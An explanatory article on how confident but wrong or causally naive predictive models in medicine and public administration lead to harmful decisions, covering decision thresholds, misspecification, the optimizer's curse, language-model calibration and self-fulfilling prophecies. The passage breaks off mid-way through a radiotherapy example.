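# Harms from acting confidently on wrong models in predictive decision-support systems

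## What does it mean to act confidently on a wrong model?

A predictive decision-support system is a rule or model that makes an estimate about a case, which a person or procedure then uses to choose an action. Some systems are elaborate, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the model's second version at four American health systems. Other decision-support systems only match one set of records against another, as when the British tax authority stopped child benefit for some families because their travel records wrongly suggested that they had left the country for good. Either kind can leave out something important and still produce an estimate that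 looks firm. Acting on that estimate can hurt people even if nobody meant them harm.

### From data to outcome

The chain has the same parts in every field. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical study of men whose blood test for prostate-specific antigen has come back high. The data are the men's results on several markers. A model uses these to estimate the probability that a man has high-grade prostate cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. A decision rule maps the estimate to an action, often through a threshold such as "take a biopsy if the probability is 10% or more". The biopsy is the action, and the outcome is what happens to the man. He may learn of a lethal cancer in time to treat it, or he may go through a painful procedure, with some risk of sepsis, without benefit.

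Most familiar measures of a model's quality assess only its estimates. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the people given a 20% estimate, about 20% should have the disease. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) want developers to report both, but warn that good results on both do not show that a model should guide decisions, because neither measure accounts for the consequences of mistakes.

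A model with a high AUC can still produce terrible advice. Vickers and colleagues give the hypothetical example of dividing every estimate from the prostate model by ten. The AUC stays the same because the ranking of the men doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk hears that his risk is 4% and skips the biopsy.

Confidence is the probability that a model or a person attaches to a claim, or the narrowness of the range given for an estimate. "There is a 97% chance" expresses the first kind of confidence, and "the risk lies between 9% and 11%" expresses the second. A model's confidence is a fact about the model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines an AI system's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from its internal model, and adds that there is in principle no reason to expect that model to match reality.

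### Five ways of being wrong

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the data. Nearly every model is misspecified to some degree. Watson and Holmes (2015) argue in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* that how much this matters depends on the decision. Their example is a statistician who assumes a bell curve when the data follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones are rare.

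Suppose waiting times in a clinic follow an exponential distribution with an average of one hour. A bell curve with the same average and spread would work well enough for a manager who only needs the total hours of waiting. But it puts the chance of a wait of more than four hours at about one in 740, when the real figure is about one in 55. That error would badly mislead a manager deciding whether anybody should check on people who wait that long.

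A model can also fit its own data very well and still be wrong for the job, so misspecification in the strict sense is not the only way a model can be wrong. Five ways matter most here.

- The model predicts a stand-in for what matters. One that looked for any prostate cancer would also flag men with low-grade tumours, whose detection counts as overdiagnosis.
- It omits a variable. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimates that the choice of model could wrongly put 3.8 million patients in England in line for statins, mostly depending on whether the model includes the long-term trend in cardiovascular disease.
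- It mistakes a correlation for the effect of acting. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect infection, so a sepsis model that uses those orders as a predictor may show a lower risk if the doctor holds the drug back.
- It comes from another population. Wong and colleagues found that a cut-off score of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan while Emory Healthcare reached 60% with a cut-off of 37, so Michigan would miss more cases if it copied Emory's number.
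- It understates its own uncertainty. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, contrast two calculators for brain injury, one of which prints a range of 48% to 69% around its estimate of 59%, while the other prints a single figure.

The statin study found that the usual population-level performance measures did not detect how unstable the individual predictions were. Two models can score equally well on those measures and still give different predictions for the same patient.

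Causal errors are even harder to detect from data. The treatment effect is the difference an action makes to the outcome, compared with not taking it. A model can estimate this correctly for the patients it learned from and still get it wrong once someone changes another cause of the outcome. Bellot and colleagues construct a small example with two treatments and a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Their two causal models agree on everything observable about ordinary patients under either treatment, but disagree when patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Treatment A then succeeds for 80% of patients and treatment B for 20% if the first model is true, compared with 40% and 80% if the second is true. More data on ordinary patients would never show which model is true, so a system that had learned the wrong one could recommend the worse treatment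 without any sign of doubt.

Leaving out uncertainty can change a decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy, but averaging over the uncertainty in the equation's parameters gives 4.7%, so he would not. Their uncertainty ranges mainly show how far an estimate would move if the developers had drawn a different sample from the same population. A variable missing from the model would be missing in every such sample, so the range can be narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

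### When acting pays

Suppose that acting correctly on a case gains B and acting wrongly costs C, both compared with leaving the case alone. If p is the probability that acting is correct, the average gain from acting is

pB − (1 − p)C.

This is above zero exactly when

p > C / (B + C).

That fraction is the threshold. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer does four times as much harm as a needless procedure, so the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. People can disagree about B and C in good faith. Van Calster and colleagues report that, for a model that helps decide on surgery for ovarian tumours, discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%.

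The threshold also depends on an easily overlooked assumption about the treatment effect. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. It breaks even for people at 10% risk, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. For a drug that cuts the risk by a fifth, the break-even point is 5%. If a hospital assumes a fifth when the true figure is a tenth, everyone with a risk between 5% and 10% gets a drug that does them more harm than good on average, even if the model's risk estimates are perfect.

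In an invented example, B is 1,000 and C is 500, so the threshold for acting is 500/1,500, or one third. A model estimates p at 0.8, well above the threshold, which implies an average gain of 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 500 = 700 per action. But the true p is 0.05, so each action loses an average of 0.95 × 500 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 425. An office that acts on a thousand such cases expects to gain 700,000 but loses 425,000.

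The same sum can be written as (B + C) × (p − threshold), here 1,500 × (p − 1/3), where p is the true probability, not the model's estimate. The estimate only determines whether anyone acts. If they do, the result depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, proves the equivalent for groups: acting on the flagged cases beats acting on nobody exactly when the share of them that really have the condition exceeds the threshold. In the invented office that share is 5% and would need to be above 33%. Overestimated risks cause harm by adding people whose true risk is below the threshold to the group that gets treated. Underestimated risks leave people untreated whose true risk is above it, and the model can then do worse than treating everyone. According to *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*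 (2022), medical statisticians call a model "clinically harmful" if there is some threshold at which using it is worse than the better of treating everyone and treating nobody.

A wrong estimate does not by itself cause a loss. If the model's estimate is 0.8 and the truth is 0.4, acting still gains 100 per case. If the estimate is 0.3 and the truth is 0.05, the estimate is six times too high but still below the threshold, so nobody acts and nothing is lost. Staff at the invented office could limit the damage from their bad model by trying it on ten cases first. They would expect eight successes, most likely see one or none, and lose around 4,250. This safeguard works only if the outcomes reveal the mistake, and the outcomes of a self-fulfilling prediction do not. Such a prediction looks accurate because acting on it helped to bring about what it predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality*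 (2026) describes these predictions as a source of unintended harm.

Damage occurs when the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of the threshold and people act on many cases before they find out. Confidence alone does not cause it. If the estimate and the true value are both 0.95, acting gains 925 per case, and an office that declined to act on a thousand such cases out of general distrust of models would forgo 925,000.

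### Harm compared with what?

The loss of 425 is relative to doing nothing, but an office that installs a system was usually doing something before. For judging such systems, harm is an outcome worse for the people affected than they would have had under the practice the system replaced. If the staff would have acted on all thousand of those cases anyway, the model added no harm. Intent may matter a great deal for blame, but it does not affect whether harm occurred. A family whose payments stop by mistake loses the same amount of money whether the official wanted to punish them or to protect public funds.

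Philosophers have long argued about what to compare an action with when deciding whether it harms someone. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted view, the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a default action, such as a placebo or standard care. In their opening example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so the average treatment effect is the same. But the first treatment harms no one, while the second harms 10% of all patients, because half of the people it kills would have lived without it.

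In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) prefer a causal account, on which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for that person than some default. One reason they give is cases like that of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so a plain counterfactual comparison finds no harm, but it seems obvious that the bomb harmed them. Richens and colleagues reply that a formal causal analysis lets the counterfactual account handle such cases.

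For decision-support systems, the choice of default causes more trouble than the choice between the two accounts. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a doctor would probably have found, while the hospital compares it only with what could have happened under the best available policy, which is to use the system. If the default is the practice that the system replaced, the family is right that the system harmed the patient, but the hospital may still be right to keep using it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the family's comparison and counts a harm wherever an expert would have judged a case correctly alone but gets it wrong with the system.

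Richens and colleagues show how to build harm avoidance into a system by subtracting from the value of each action a penalty proportional to the harm it causes. They concede that an agent built this way can still do harm if its model is misspecified. This is because the agent has to calculate the expected harm from that same model. In the invented office, with p at 0.8, it expects a benefit of 800 per case and a harm of 100, so it would go ahead even if its designers had told it to count each unit of harm seven times. The true figures are a benefit of 50 and a harm of 475.

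## Where does unwarranted confidence come from?

The invented office's model put the chance of success at 0.8 when it was 0.05. Confidence like that can come from how a model learns, from what its uncertainty calculation leaves out, from routinely picking the option that looks best, or from using the model on people unlike those in its training data. People are often overconfident too, but a model can produce unwarranted confidence even without human overconfidence.

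### Learning when the truth is not an option

Suppose a clinic wants to know how often patients respond to a drug. The true response rate is 0.5, but the clinic's software considers only 0.4 and 0.7, which it initially treats as equally likely. After each patient's result, it uses Bayes' rule to multiply the odds between the two rates by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that result. Each response multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.4/0.7, and each non-response multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, so one of each multiplies them by 0.24/0.21, or 8/7. After 100 patients, half of whom responded, the odds are (8/7)^50, or about 800 to 1, and the software assigns a probability of 99.9% to a false response rate.

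The Kullback-Leibler divergence explains why 0.4 wins. It measures how far a model's probabilities f are from the true probabilities g, by averaging the logarithm of their ratio over the results that really occur:

D(g‖f) = Σ g(x) ln[g(x)/f(x)].

For the candidate 0.4, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6), or about 0.020. For 0.7 it is about 0.087. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so both candidates have a positive divergence, but 0.4 has the smaller one. Each patient adds, on average, the difference between the two divergences, about 0.067, to the logarithm of the odds. A hundred patients therefore add 6.7, which again gives odds of about 800 to 1. A thousand patients would typically take the odds to about 10^29 to 1.

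Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameter value that makes the data most probable. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive that, as the data grow, the estimate converges on the member of the model family with the smallest divergence from the true distribution, under technical conditions that Halbert White set out in 1982. If the family excludes the true distribution, that member is the best-fitting wrong model. For the Bayesian version, Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that belief ends up confined to a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the prior and the real distribution of the data.

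That set can contain more than one value, and Berk gave an example in which belief never settles. Similarly, if the clinic's candidates were 0.4 and 0.6, the odds would not converge, because both values are equally far from 0.5. After 1,000 patients, the odds would exceed 1,000 to 1 in favour of one candidate or the other in about six samples out of ten. Two clinics with the same software and the same kind of patients could become nearly certain of opposite conclusions.

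Whether the false belief does harm depends on the decision. Suppose that the drug is worth giving if more than 45% of patients respond. The true rate is 50%, so the clinic should give it. If the software averages its two candidate response rates, weighted by their probabilities, it will recommend against the drug once the odds in favour of 0.4 pass 5 to 1. That happens in about 82% of samples of 100 patients, 99% of samples of 500 and more than 99.9% of samples of 1,000, so the clinic becomes more likely to make the wrong decision as it collects more evidence. About 1 in 35 samples of 100 patients contains 60 or more responders, which pushes the odds to at least 300 to 1 in favour of 0.7, and the clinic would then make the right decision because of a different false belief.

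Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so it can't reveal the problem. A person who looked at the raw data would see 50 responders out of 100, a result that would come up less than 3% of the time if the rate were 0.4 and even less often if it were 0.7. This check is easy with one number but much harder in a model with hundreds of variables, where the overall average can match the data while the estimates for some groups are far off.

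The usual margins of error can also be wrong. The Stanford notes give the example of an exponential distribution fitted to data that may not follow one. The textbook formula for the standard error, the typical size of an estimate's random error, assumes that the spread of the data equals their mean. If the real spread is three times the mean, the formula gives a standard error a third of the correct size. A correction called the sandwich estimator uses the observed spread instead, which corrects the width of the margin of error. But the corrected range still surrounds the wrong model's best-fitting value, so it may well exclude the true one.

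### What the model's own uncertainty leaves out

Even developers who report a range around each estimate usually compute that range from the model, so it covers only what the model allows for. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) call the hypothetical world in which our simulations are perfect "model-land". People are in model-land when they treat the share of simulations with a given outcome as the real probability of that outcome. Thompson and Smith argue that this amounts to an expert judgement that the model's structure is perfect, which is often demonstrably false.

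Unwarranted confidence can come from leaving out the chance of a "Big Surprise", in which something the model can't simulate turns out to have important consequences. Unlike an ordinary forecast error, which calls for an update, a Big Surprise invalidates the forecast, because all the forecast's probabilities were conditional on assumptions that have turned out to be wrong. The model can't calculate the probability of such an event, and people who ignore that probability are implicitly setting it to zero.

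Thompson and Smith give the example of the average global temperature in 2100. Climate models generated a 90% range for it, but the experts behind an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside that range. Many of these experts had worked on the models themselves. Their judgement raises the chance of a result outside the range from 10% to about 33%. If the temperature always falls outside the range when the models are badly wrong, this implies about a 26% chance that they are, since 0.74 × 0.9 is about two thirds. An investment that is worthwhile only if the temperature has at least an 80% chance of staying within the range would look worthwhile on the models' figure but not on the experts'.

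In some systems, a small structural mistake in the model is enough to ruin a forecast. In the butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions of a chaotic system grows into a huge one. Forecasters deal with this by running the model from many slightly different starting points. Thompson and Smith describe a "Hawkmoth Effect", in which slightly wrong equations can produce a badly wrong forecast even if the starting conditions are perfect. Running several different models doesn't solve this, because the number of possible structures is unlimited and nobody knows whether the handful that exist are a fair sample. Leonard Smith, in *Minimizing Model ‘Misuse’*, warns about "self-inflicted wounds" when people mistake the diversity of their models for the uncertainty in their future.

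The Hawkmoth argument applies to systems whose errors compound over time, such as the atmosphere. It doesn't carry over directly to a sepsis score or a benefits rule, which makes one calculation from one record. There, a slightly wrong equation will usually give a slightly wrong number. But the missing probability still matters in these cases. For example, a rule that treats a missing return flight as proof of emigration assigns no probability to the travel records being incomplete.

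Thompson and Smith would keep using models, but they want each forecast to come with a statement of its limitations. They describe two ways to get one. The better way is to test the model repeatedly on new cases and count how often it is right. This works for "weather-like" tasks, where outcomes arrive quickly. In "climate-like" tasks the outcome comes too late to help, so experts have to judge how far to trust the model, partly from how well it reproduces the past. They should then state a probability of a Big Surprise.

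Thompson and Smith's work with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities, shows how this can help with decisions. After an alert, the network has 72 hours to decide whether to release funds and where to send them. Forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan are reasonably reliable several days ahead, so the network can act on them with confidence. If a forecast turns out to contain almost no information, Thompson and Smith would leave it out of the discussion. They argue that consulting it merely because it's the best available would, at best, slow the decision down.

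One weakness of this approach is that an expert's estimate of the chance of a Big Surprise is very hard to check in the cases where it's most needed. The IPCC's estimate could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and nobody will know until 2100. But leaving the estimate out amounts to setting the chance at zero, which is also a judgement, and a less plausible one.

### Picking the best-looking option

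Estimates that are right on average can still mislead someone who picks the option with the highest one. Suppose a health service compares ten programmes that are all worth exactly 0, using unbiased estimates whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking programme will appear to be worth 1.54 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The exaggeration is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four, so it grows more and more slowly as options are added.

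Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves this by comparing the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, because people choose the option with the highest estimate. Its true value is at most as high as the best option's. So the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's excess is zero on average, so the chosen option's average excess is zero or more.

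The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, but the exaggeration still averages 0.54. The 2006 paper printed 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, reported that the effect is substantially larger and fades more slowly than they had thought. Errors shared by all the estimates also weaken the curse, because they raise or lower every estimate together.

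The choice may be sensible, but a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the problem is the estimate of what the choice will achieve. In its example, a decision-maker chooses between two options in each of many groups of cases, always picks the one with the higher estimate, and then averages the winning estimates to get the value of the whole policy. That average is systematically too high. A hospital would make this mistake if it assigned each patient the treatment with the highest predicted benefit and then added up those predictions to decide whether the system was worth buying.

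This can easily lead to harm if the alternative is to keep an existing practice. If adopting one of the ten worthless programmes costs 1, then in about 82% of such comparisons at least one will seem to be worth more than that, and the health service will pay 1 for no benefit.

Smith and Winkler recommend what they call "disciplined skepticism". The decision-maker treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and moves it towards what was plausible before the measurement. Suppose that the true values of options of this kind follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation τ, and that the estimate has a standard error of σ. Bayes' rule then gives

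shrunk estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

If m is 0 and both τ and σ are 1, the fraction is one half. The highest of ten estimates will then average 2.18, while the true value of that option will average 1.09, so halving the estimate removes the disappointment on average.

Shrinkage can also change which option has the highest estimate. With the same m and τ, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.4, while an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2. The option that looked worse is therefore the better choice.

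This depends on a sound prior, which here means good values for m and τ. If the health service in the example believed that τ was 3, it would multiply by 0.9 and expect 1.96 from an option worth 1.09, so most of the exaggeration would remain. If it believed that τ was 0.5, it would expect 0.44 and might reject a useful option. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because it's unclear where these distributions should come from.

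A long record of similar decisions is one good source for learning how large real effects tend to be. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) tested shrinkage on 167 online experiments at Meta, each of which had been run twice. Taking the first result at face value gave an average error of 1.28 thousandths. Shrinking all the results with one common setting cut this to 1.12, and letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments cut it to 1.01, 21% below the face-value figure. In simulations, the common setting did best when the prior was right, but the variable method held up better when the prior was wrong. A company that runs hundreds of similar experiments has the record it needs to estimate typical effects, while a hospital buying its first predictive alert has much less to go on.

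The right correction also depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between finding the best option and estimating what the chosen option is worth, and argues that no single correction is best for both.

Shrinkage of this kind deals with random error. If a model is systematically wrong, the option that looks best may be one the model overrates, however much data there is. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example that can be pictured as choosing a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises steadily until the dose reaches, say, 0.99, then plunges to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data from randomly assigned doses fits a straight line through the origin. The line is extremely accurate for nearly all doses, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum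 benefit. But it keeps rising, so the analyst would choose a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5% of the maximum and the real benefit is zero. Splitting the data and fitting a second line to check the first wouldn't help, because the second line would be identical.

Researchers often use this kind of evaluation. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 *Management Science* papers that estimated a model from data, used it to choose a policy and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement relied on a model's predictions of what would have happened under the new policy, and 35 used the same model to choose and evaluate the policy. The most common defence, in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately.

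Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, a task for which several countries already use algorithms. They built the simulated data so that no policy could beat random assignment. The standard evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range reported in published studies of real refugees. This doesn't show that the real gains are zero. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original research teams re-estimated its gains without relying on a model's predictions.

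### Using a model on new people and new questions

The straight line fails because the dose it recommends lies in a region that contributed little to the fit. Using a model in a new place or at a later time can also expose it to unfamiliar cases.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at a hospital where 20% of patients have a disease, and a clinic where only 5% have it adopts the model. Sick patients have the same symptoms and test results in both places, and so do healthy patients. The overall odds of disease are 1 to 4 at the hospital and 1 to 19 at the clinic, so the model overstates every clinic patient's odds by a factor of 4.75. A clinic patient with an estimate of 50% has an actual risk of about 17%. If the threshold for treatment is 20%, the clinic will treat this patient when it shouldn't. The AUC wouldn't reveal this error, or estimates that are all ten times too low, because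 it depends only on how the model ranks patients.

Similar problems arise when people use language models as advisers. A language model can output a confidence level with each answer, and researchers usually test these levels with the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence level, measure the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence level and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better on both measures.

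*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can have zero calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. This happens, for example, when a model answers 70% of questions correctly and states a confidence of 70% every time.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prompted 15 frontier language models to state their confidence and compared their Brier scores. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. In a hypothetical example, someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of about 0.19. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% confidence gets about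 0.27, which is worse.

Small models can be very overconfident. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 13.79% of its maths questions right and had a calibration error of 0.77. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 91%.

Researchers have partly reduced these errors, but the improvement often shrinks when the questions change. *Confidence Before Answering* also tested add-on components that estimate whether an answer is right. These could improve calibration on the kind of questions used to train them, but the gains didn't consistently carry over to programming and factual questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence more accurately on maths problems, then tested them on three sets of science and general knowledge questions. The method still helped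 on these, though calibration on unfamiliar material "remains challenging", according to the paper.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models on maths questions in some groups of languages and tested them in others. The calibration error averaged 0.14 with the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words and 0.08 with the paper's new method. Another version of the method was very well calibrated on familiar data, but did worse than the models' word probabilities when it was calibrated on one set of maths questions and tested on another. The method's mathematical guarantee also no longer holds once the test data differ from the calibration data.

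Some of this overconfidence may come from how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested had well-calibrated internal information about whether an answer was right, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to that information. Adjusting the stated confidence to match it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. If that result holds for other kinds of questions, the adjustment would help people who rely on models' stated confidence.

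These results are limited as evidence about decision support because the tests under changed conditions used maths, programming and general knowledge questions with agreed answers, and the models with known sizes were fairly small. None of the tests measured how well calibrated a language model is when it advises a doctor about a patient or an official about a claim. The results show that good calibration on one set of questions is weak evidence of good calibration on another, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how large the error would be on its own wards.

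### What more data and flexible models can fix

Some of these problems come from crude models and small samples. If the clinic's software had treated every response rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, it would have reached the right decision about the drug in 86% of samples of 100 patients, up from 18%. With 1,000 patients, it would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. More data also weaken the optimizer's curse. A hundred times as much data cuts the random error to a tenth, so the best of the ten worthless programmes would appear to be worth about 0.15.

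But even a family of models with infinitely many parameters can exclude the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that belief then still concentrates near the best-fitting wrong models. Flexible methods such as random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, also need regularisation to stop them from fitting random noise. Regularisation pulls estimates towards zero where there isn't much data. Bastani and colleagues construct a second example in which the family contains the truth, the treatments are random and the analyst splits the data, yet regularisation alone produces false gains that can be arbitrarily large. The bias is small across the old cases but can be large for the cases that a new policy creates.

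Thompson and Smith note that in some fields where models have become much more complex, adding a component may fail to improve the forecasts or make them worse. Language models are among the most flexible models, and developers train them on enormous amounts of text, but *Confidence Before Answering* found severe overconfidence in models trained only to give correct answers. It concluded that better accuracy alone doesn't teach a model to express uncertainty reliably.

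Neither a more flexible model nor more data corrects errors in the records. Suppose the clinic counts patients as responders if they stop coming back, so its records show a response rate of 0.5 when the true rate is 0.4. A flexible model will fit the recorded rate perfectly. A 95% range calculated from 100 records will include the true rate slightly less than half the time, and one from 400 records only about 2% of the time, because the extra data narrow the range around the wrong rate. Neither remedy helps with a variable that nobody recorded either, because even a flexible model can't use it.

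A change of population is different, because data from the new population can reveal it quickly. In the example of the disease that affects 20% of patients at the hospital and 5% at the clinic, another million hospital records would not reduce the error. But among the first 100 clinic patients given an estimate of 50%, only about 17 would have the disease.

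## How can an accurate prediction lead to a harmful decision?

A hospital could harm patients by acting on a predictive model even if the model is well calibrated, suits the local population and comes with a realistic margin of error. Such a model correctly estimates what usually happens to patients like the one being treated, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what difference the treatment would make. The prediction can suggest one decision when the treatment's effect supports the opposite one.

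### Risk and the effect of acting

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) separates these questions with notation from causal inference. Let X be everything the system knows about a person, and let Y be 1 if a bad outcome such as death occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Y(1) is what the person's outcome would be with the action, and Y(0) is what it would be without it. E is the average over people with the same X.

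- Risk under past practice, E[Y|X], is how often the outcome occurred among similar people in the records, whatever anyone did for them.
- Risk without the action, E[Y(0)|X], is how often the outcome would occur if nobody acted. Researchers often call this the baseline risk.
- The effect of acting, E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X], is the treatment effect among these people. It is negative if the action prevents deaths.

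An ordinary prediction model estimates the first quantity, because every old record contains an X and a Y. Suppose that past decisions depended only on X and on chance, and that a share t of the people with a given X received the action. Then

E[Y|X] = (1 − t) × E[Y(0)|X] + t × E[Y(1)|X].

A low recorded risk for a group of people can mean that they were never in much danger, or that they were in great danger and somebody rescued them. The model gives the same estimate in both cases.

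The estimate also goes out of date when practice changes. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite Koepke and Robinson's warning about "zombie predictions" in American courts. A risk score based on old records will overestimate the danger of releasing defendants if a reform has since reduced rearrests.

The effect of acting is much harder to estimate, because nobody ever sees both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. Researchers have to compare similar people who did and didn't receive the action. This works only if, for each X, some people received the action and others didn't, and if nothing outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. A randomised trial guarantees the second condition, but ordinary hospital records don't.

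### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known example comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a simpler system, which learned readable rules, found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

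The rule described a real pattern in the data. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous for pneumonia patients that they usually sent those who had it straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked very well. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. Caruana (2017) pointed out in a talk that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so using it for admissions could have hurt patients with asthma. The researchers judged the neural network too risky and used the less accurate logistic regression instead.

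Some invented numbers show how much harm such a model could do. Suppose that 1,000 people come to a hospital with pneumonia.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
| Share admitted in the past | 100% | 50% |
| Risk of death under past practice | 8% | 11% |
| Risk of death if sent home | 30% | 12% |
| Risk of death if admitted | 8% | 10% |
| Effect of admission | −22 points | −2 points |

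Under past practice, the hospital uses 550 beds and 107 patients die. It then adopts a model that is perfectly calibrated for risk under past practice, and gives the 550 beds to the patients with the highest estimates. The model estimates an 11% risk of death for everyone without asthma and 8% for everyone with it, so all the beds go to patients without asthma. This moves 100 beds from patients with asthma, whose risk a bed cuts by 22 percentage points, to patients without asthma, whose risk it cuts by 2 points, and deaths rise from 107 to 127.

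Ranking patients by their risk without admission, or by the effect of admission, would have put the asthma patients first. Testing the model on more old records wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records did die less often. The researchers noticed it only because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to find it odd. Caruana worried that the neural network might contain other bad patterns that the rule-learning system had missed. A readable model helps only if somebody recognises that the pattern results from past treatment, which is easy with asthma but might be much harder with an obscure blood test.

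The hospital would discover the error fairly soon, because the model gives asthma patients an 8% risk of death and 30% of those sent home would die. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, call this a self-defeating prophecy of low risk. They consider self-fulfilling prophecies of high risk more insidious, because the people running the system can take the accurate predictions as evidence that the bad outcomes were unavoidable.

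### Predictions that come true because people act on them

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest expected survival, on the assumption that the side effects are worth bearing for them. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours.

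Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of these patients survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months either way.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a fast tumour | 40% | 20% |
| Survival with a slow tumour | 70% | 70% |
| Survival overall | 55% | 45% |
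| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

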